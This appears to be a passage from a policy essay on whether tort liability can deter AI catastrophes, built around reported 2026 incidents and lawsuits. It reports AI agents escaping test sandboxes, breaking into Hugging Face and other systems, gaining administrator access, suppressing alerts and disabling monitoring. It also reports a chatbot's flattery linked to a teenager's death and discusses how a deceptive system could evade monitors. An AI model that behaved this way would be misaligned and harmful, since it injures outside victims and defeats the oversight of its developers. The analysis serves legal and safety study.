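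Hugging Face looks like the kind of plaintiff Weil's proposal depends on. It suffered a small harm and knew who was responsible, and the agents could have done much more damage to a more important target. But its chief executive, Clément Delangue, decided not to sue. He told CNN that a company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the wish for long litigation against the largest AI developers, according to a Russian-language summary, *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026). He instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to develop better cyber defences. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that he also wanted complete records of what the agents had done.

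A payment of $100 million would equal the expected harm from a 1 in 10,000 chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe. But Delangue was asking for help with defences and did not offer the figure as a price for that risk. His decision also depended on current law. If Hugging Face could have won a billion dollars in punitive damages, it could easily have found lawyers willing to work for a share of the award.

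Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found similar failures. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, and that a malicious software package from one model had run on 15 systems. In August, Anthropic said it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

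OpenAI's models had also reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists foreign government databases of sensitive health information among the agents' targets. Damages for such a breach are harder to estimate than damages for a broken machine, because a patient may never learn that an agent opened her file, and if she does, she may have no financial loss to prove.

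None of these victims seems to have sued in the first months. Constantin notes that, at the end of September, CNBC described a case brought by an outside group as apparently the first public attempt to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems.

### Lawsuits that ask for orders

The outside group was Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit. It claims the right to sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the breach. It wants a court to bar OpenAI from entering other people's computers without permission, whether through its employees or its agents, and does not seek damages. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, says he hopes such an order would lead the whole industry to change how it develops AI (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

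One difficulty for LASST is proving intent. It alleges that the agents entered Hugging Face's systems knowingly, and that OpenAI's staff either knew or were wilfully blind. OpenAI describes the agents' behaviour as "dangerous actions that no human directed" in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and of creating a public nuisance, a wrong that affects a whole community. He wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices and wants the company to give up any profits from the practices he objects to, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He is also asking for a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per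 violation from each defendant.

The penalty depends heavily on what a court counts as a violation. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If 80 incidents counted as one violation each, the two named defendants would owe a total of $400,000. Investigators reconstructed about 17,600 separate actions by the agents in the July attack, and if each counted as a violation, the total would be $88 million. A $1 billion penalty would require 200,000 violations. Weil's calculation would start at $1 billion if the attack had revealed a 1 in 1,000 chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe.

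The number of violations doesn't necessarily reflect how much worse an incident could have been. Bonta raises the larger danger, quoting current and former OpenAI employees on the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". But that danger is more relevant to his request for court orders than to the size of the penalty.

California's nuisance claim could matter more than the money at stake, because it could let a court restrict OpenAI for harm it might do, which an ordinary negligence claim cannot achieve. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. If a judge agrees, the judge would face a regulator's problem of deciding which precautions work.

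#### Surprising and foreseeable

OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot". The attack was sudden, had an identifiable cause, and surprised people. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Delangue as saying it felt "very weird and unprecedented". Surprise draws attention to a precursor, but it also helps a defendant, because negligence law generally covers only harm the defendant could have foreseen. Bonta therefore insists that the attack was "entirely foreseeable".

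Two years earlier, Van der Merwe and other legal scholars had imagined a similar case, in which a company asks its model to write a computer worm during a safety test. The worm gets through a gap in the company's containment and spreads to millions of machines. They thought the company would plausibly be liable under existing law. A developer whose agents escape after July 2026 will find it even harder to argue that nobody could have expected it, so this precursor can strengthen later claims even though its own victim never sued.

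OpenAI replied to California that Bonta had singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. That would help somewhat in a negligence case, because courts compare a firm with others in its industry. But a court can still find a firm negligent if the whole industry is careless. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owner of two tugboats responsible for not equipping them with working radios, although few tugs had them.

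#### Eighty incidents, 27 of them public

By the time California sued, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 losses of control but had admitted more than 80 to investigators. Bonta accuses the company of refusing to describe the rest in detail. OpenAI says it has published technical and independent reports and has engaged constructively with his office.

Bonta's office learned through an investigation, without waiting for an injured person to sue, that there had been more incidents than OpenAI published. This gap is consistent with Ramakrishnan's prediction that liability would discourage developers from disclosing poorly understood risks. But some of the unpublished incidents may have been trivial, and publishing others might have helped an attacker. Whatever the reason, other laboratories could learn little from the incidents that OpenAI did not publish.

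### What made the companies change

OpenAI changed its practices considerably after the July attack. In August it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, and described more isolated sandboxes, tighter limits on internet access and closer monitoring. In September it paused more of its work after another agent escaped. Reuters then reported that it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

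OpenAI wasn't responding to a damages claim when it made the August changes. Delangue had already said that Hugging Face would not sue, and the first lawsuit came only at the end of September. OpenAI might have been anticipating claims from future victims, which is how liability should work in theory, but it publicly attributed the changes to its test results and the need for better safeguards. This is weak evidence that liability didn't motivate the changes, since a company that expects lawsuits has good reason not to say that it fears them.

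Officials also put pressure on OpenAI. A coalition of state attorneys general demanded information about the breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, and California issued a subpoena in October. Reputation must have mattered too, because businesses will not give an agent access to their files if they think it may attack somebody.

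OpenAI also had a reason to control its agents that did not depend on outsiders. California alleges that swarms of experimental agents compromised the company's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. A developer that cannot control its agents may lose its research or models, much as the owner of Three Mile Island lost a reactor. This risk gives the developer a strong reason to keep agents from damaging its own systems, but a weaker reason to limit the harm to other people once the agents have escaped.

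All these pressures arrived within a few months, so we can't tell from the timing how much each contributed. The 20 September escape gives some idea of how well the changes worked. In July, OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it. In September, its systems detected the escaped agent within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before a person intervened.

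### Lawsuits over chatbots

Families have been more willing to sue than Hugging Face, and have suffered far more. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, after her 14-year-old son became attached to one and killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead. In January 2026 the company and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. Ramakrishnan includes her case in the first major batch of tort suits over foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots and agents.

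Liability may well have influenced the companies in these cases. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued it over his death. Character Technologies stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025. But the Federal Trade Commission had also begun to question chatbot companies about children's safety, and the publicity was terrible. The suits don't prove that damages caused the changes. They are still better evidence for it than the break-ins, because here injured people were suing.

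By November, at least eight states were also suing OpenAI over its chatbot. Florida sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, accusing them of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The claims include negligence and strict liability, and Florida seeks damages and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). By suing Altman personally, Florida also put pressure on someone who decides how much the company spends on safety.

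A large developer can pay for these injuries, so they are the sort of harm liability handles well. But they are only weakly connected to catastrophe, because a chatbot flattering a lonely teenager and an agent breaking out of a sandbox have different immediate causes. Parental controls that might prevent deaths among teenagers would not contain an agent. A developer that judged its overall safety by the number of chatbot injuries could make the same mistake as BP's managers, who judged the Texas City refinery's safety by falls and cut hands.

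The chatbot's flattery and the agent's damage may have a common cause. Developers train a model to score well on something they can measure, such as user approval or test results, and the model sometimes does so in ways they did not intend. If that is right, a company that learned to prevent the flattery might also learn something about the agent's failure. But it could instead settle the claims, add a filter and keep the same training method. The chatbot cases may contribute more through the law they create. A ruling on what a developer owes to a teenager could later help a company whose systems an agent has damaged.

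### Which AI catastrophes would have precursors

The dispute over liability partly depends on which catastrophe one has in mind.

| Feared catastrophe | Likely precursors | Who might claim damages beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| A vast cyberattack by AI agents | Many smaller break-ins | Owners of the damaged systems |
| An outbreak engineered with AI's help | Blocked requests and failed attempts, or none | Often nobody |
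| A system that hides its aims until it can act | Clumsy deception by weaker systems, or none | Only people whom the deception injures |

#### Cyberattacks

Cyberattacks fit Weil's proposal best. The July attack fits because it began with agents getting past their developer's controls and into other people's systems, and a larger disaster could begin the same way. Lotz mentions reports of tens of thousands of possible cases of agents misbehaving, so there may be many such events to learn from.

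Suppose a developer with $100 billion has 80 losses of control a year and a yearly 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $10 billion a year. If every incident led to a successful claim, punitive damages of $125 million each would equal that harm. If only one victim a year sued and won, the award would have to be $10 billion. If one victim won every ten years, it would have to be $100 billion, the most the developer could pay. So for this type of catastrophe, precursors may be common enough, but too few people sue over them.

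Small break-ins are also, arguably, poor precursors of the worst cyberattacks. Agents looking for test answers might stop once they find them, while a person or system trying to disable a country's power grid would have to defeat different safeguards. Better sandboxes would prevent both kinds of attack when they begin with an agent escaping from a test, but wouldn't stop a criminal using a stolen model.

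#### Engineered outbreaks

A terrorist who uses AI to help make a dangerous virus needs to succeed only once. The virus may either fail to spread, leaving nothing to notice, or start a pandemic. Attackers also work in secret. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo, but the strain was harmless and nobody fell ill. The authorities did not recognise the attack for years, and by then the cult had killed people with sarin, a nerve gas. The failed anthrax attack was a potentially useful precursor, but it gave no warning and left nobody with a legal claim.

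However, most attackers are less competent than the cult hoped to be, so several might fail visibly before one succeeds. A developer might also see suspicious requests to its model long before anybody makes a virus. Those requests are valuable information, but they injure nobody, and only the developer can see them. Even a small attack that injured people might not lead to a successful claim. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out, in discussing online theft, that a victim may never discover that AI was involved, let alone which system.

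#### Hidden aims

Filan worried that a highly capable system might cause terrible harm without causing any smaller harm first. Weil replied that a slightly different system would probably cause smaller harm first.

Recent evidence partly supports both views. OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research that found more capable models harder to supervise, according to the Associated Press. People noticed these episodes, which fits Weil's reply, but later systems may be better at avoiding notice.

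Suppose an AI system tries to deceive ten times, and its developer has the same independent chance of catching each attempt. The developer would miss all ten about 0.1 per cent of the time if that chance is 50 per cent, and about 35 per cent of the time if it is 10 per cent. If the system has learned how the monitoring works, the attempts are not independent, and ten may be no easier to catch than one. The developer needs to catch and understand deception while its systems are still bad at hiding it. A damages claim can help with this only if one of the attempts injures somebody.

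### How far to rely on liability

Weil wants liability to be the centre of AI policy, with other measures filling the gaps. Part of his argument is that nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe, so regulators have no adequate set of rules to impose. He prefers strict liability to negligence because it gives developers a reason to look for new precautions. Because courts may move too slowly, he wants legislatures to set liability rules in advance. He also wants them to require more liability insurance for more dangerous systems.

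Part of Weil's plan is to make developers face the cost of insurance as soon as they deploy a dangerous system. In the July attack, however, OpenAI was testing models internally, and one of them had not been released, so an insurance requirement that began at release would have come too late. OpenAI could still have owed damages, since negligence law covers tests as well as products.

Van der Merwe and colleagues give tort law an "important, albeit subsidiary" role, and would probably choose regulation over it if they had to pick one. They doubt liability can prevent the largest harms, partly because a company can lose only what it has, and partly because judges sometimes limit liability they consider enormous or indeterminate. But they see advantages in keeping lawsuits available alongside regulation. An industry has more trouble influencing many courts than one agency, and a court can judge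 a new kind of accident even if no regulator had written a rule for it.

Ramakrishnan also defends negligence against strict liability, arguing that it better accounts for AI's benefits to people other than the developer and its customers. He proposes two changes that would have helped Hugging Face. Courts would let a victim recover for economic or emotional injury when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. They would also let a case go to a jury without further proof of carelessness when a model does something close to a crime. Hugging Face would then not have needed to show which of OpenAI's safeguards was inadequate. Even with these changes, he considers liability alone inadequate and "in certain respects perverse", and wants government or neutral experts to check how developers investigate their risks.

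Dean Ball's 2025 framework for private governance would replace some liability with such checks. Private bodies, licensed and supervised by the government, would certify developers that met their safety standards. Joining would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. If the threat of damages does little to prevent an engineered outbreak, this change would add an inspection while giving up little deterrence. It would work less well if the certifiers missed the danger or competed for developers by setting easy standards, because developers would then face neither strict inspection nor lawsuits over misuse. The protection would not have covered the July attack, which involved no customer.

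These writers disagree most about harms like the July attack, which have precursors and potential claimants. They disagree less about catastrophes without precursors, because Weil accepts that liability works poorly if warning shots are unlikely, and the others already want someone to examine developers before any harm occurs.

### What state laws add

Under a 2025 California law, AB 316, a company cannot defend itself by arguing that its AI caused the harm on its own. LASST relies on this law in its suit against OpenAI. A plaintiff must still prove an injury and its cause, and the law does not add damages for a catastrophe that did not happen.

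Another 2025 California law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. They must explain how they use outside assessors, but the law as passed does not require an independent audit. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The Act defines catastrophic risk as involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The largest penalty for one violation is therefore less than a thousandth of the damage in a catastrophe that passes the $1 billion threshold.

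The Act's definition of a critical safety incident also leaves out many useful precursors. A developer must report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, but the attack on Hugging Face caused neither. The developer must report a harmless event only if a model deceives it to get around controls or monitoring, and the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and also leaves enforcement to the state.

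California's 2025 law on companion chatbots lets an injured user sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Ramakrishnan observes that legislatures changing the liability rules for AI developers have mostly been thinking of harms like suicides that families blame on chatbots.
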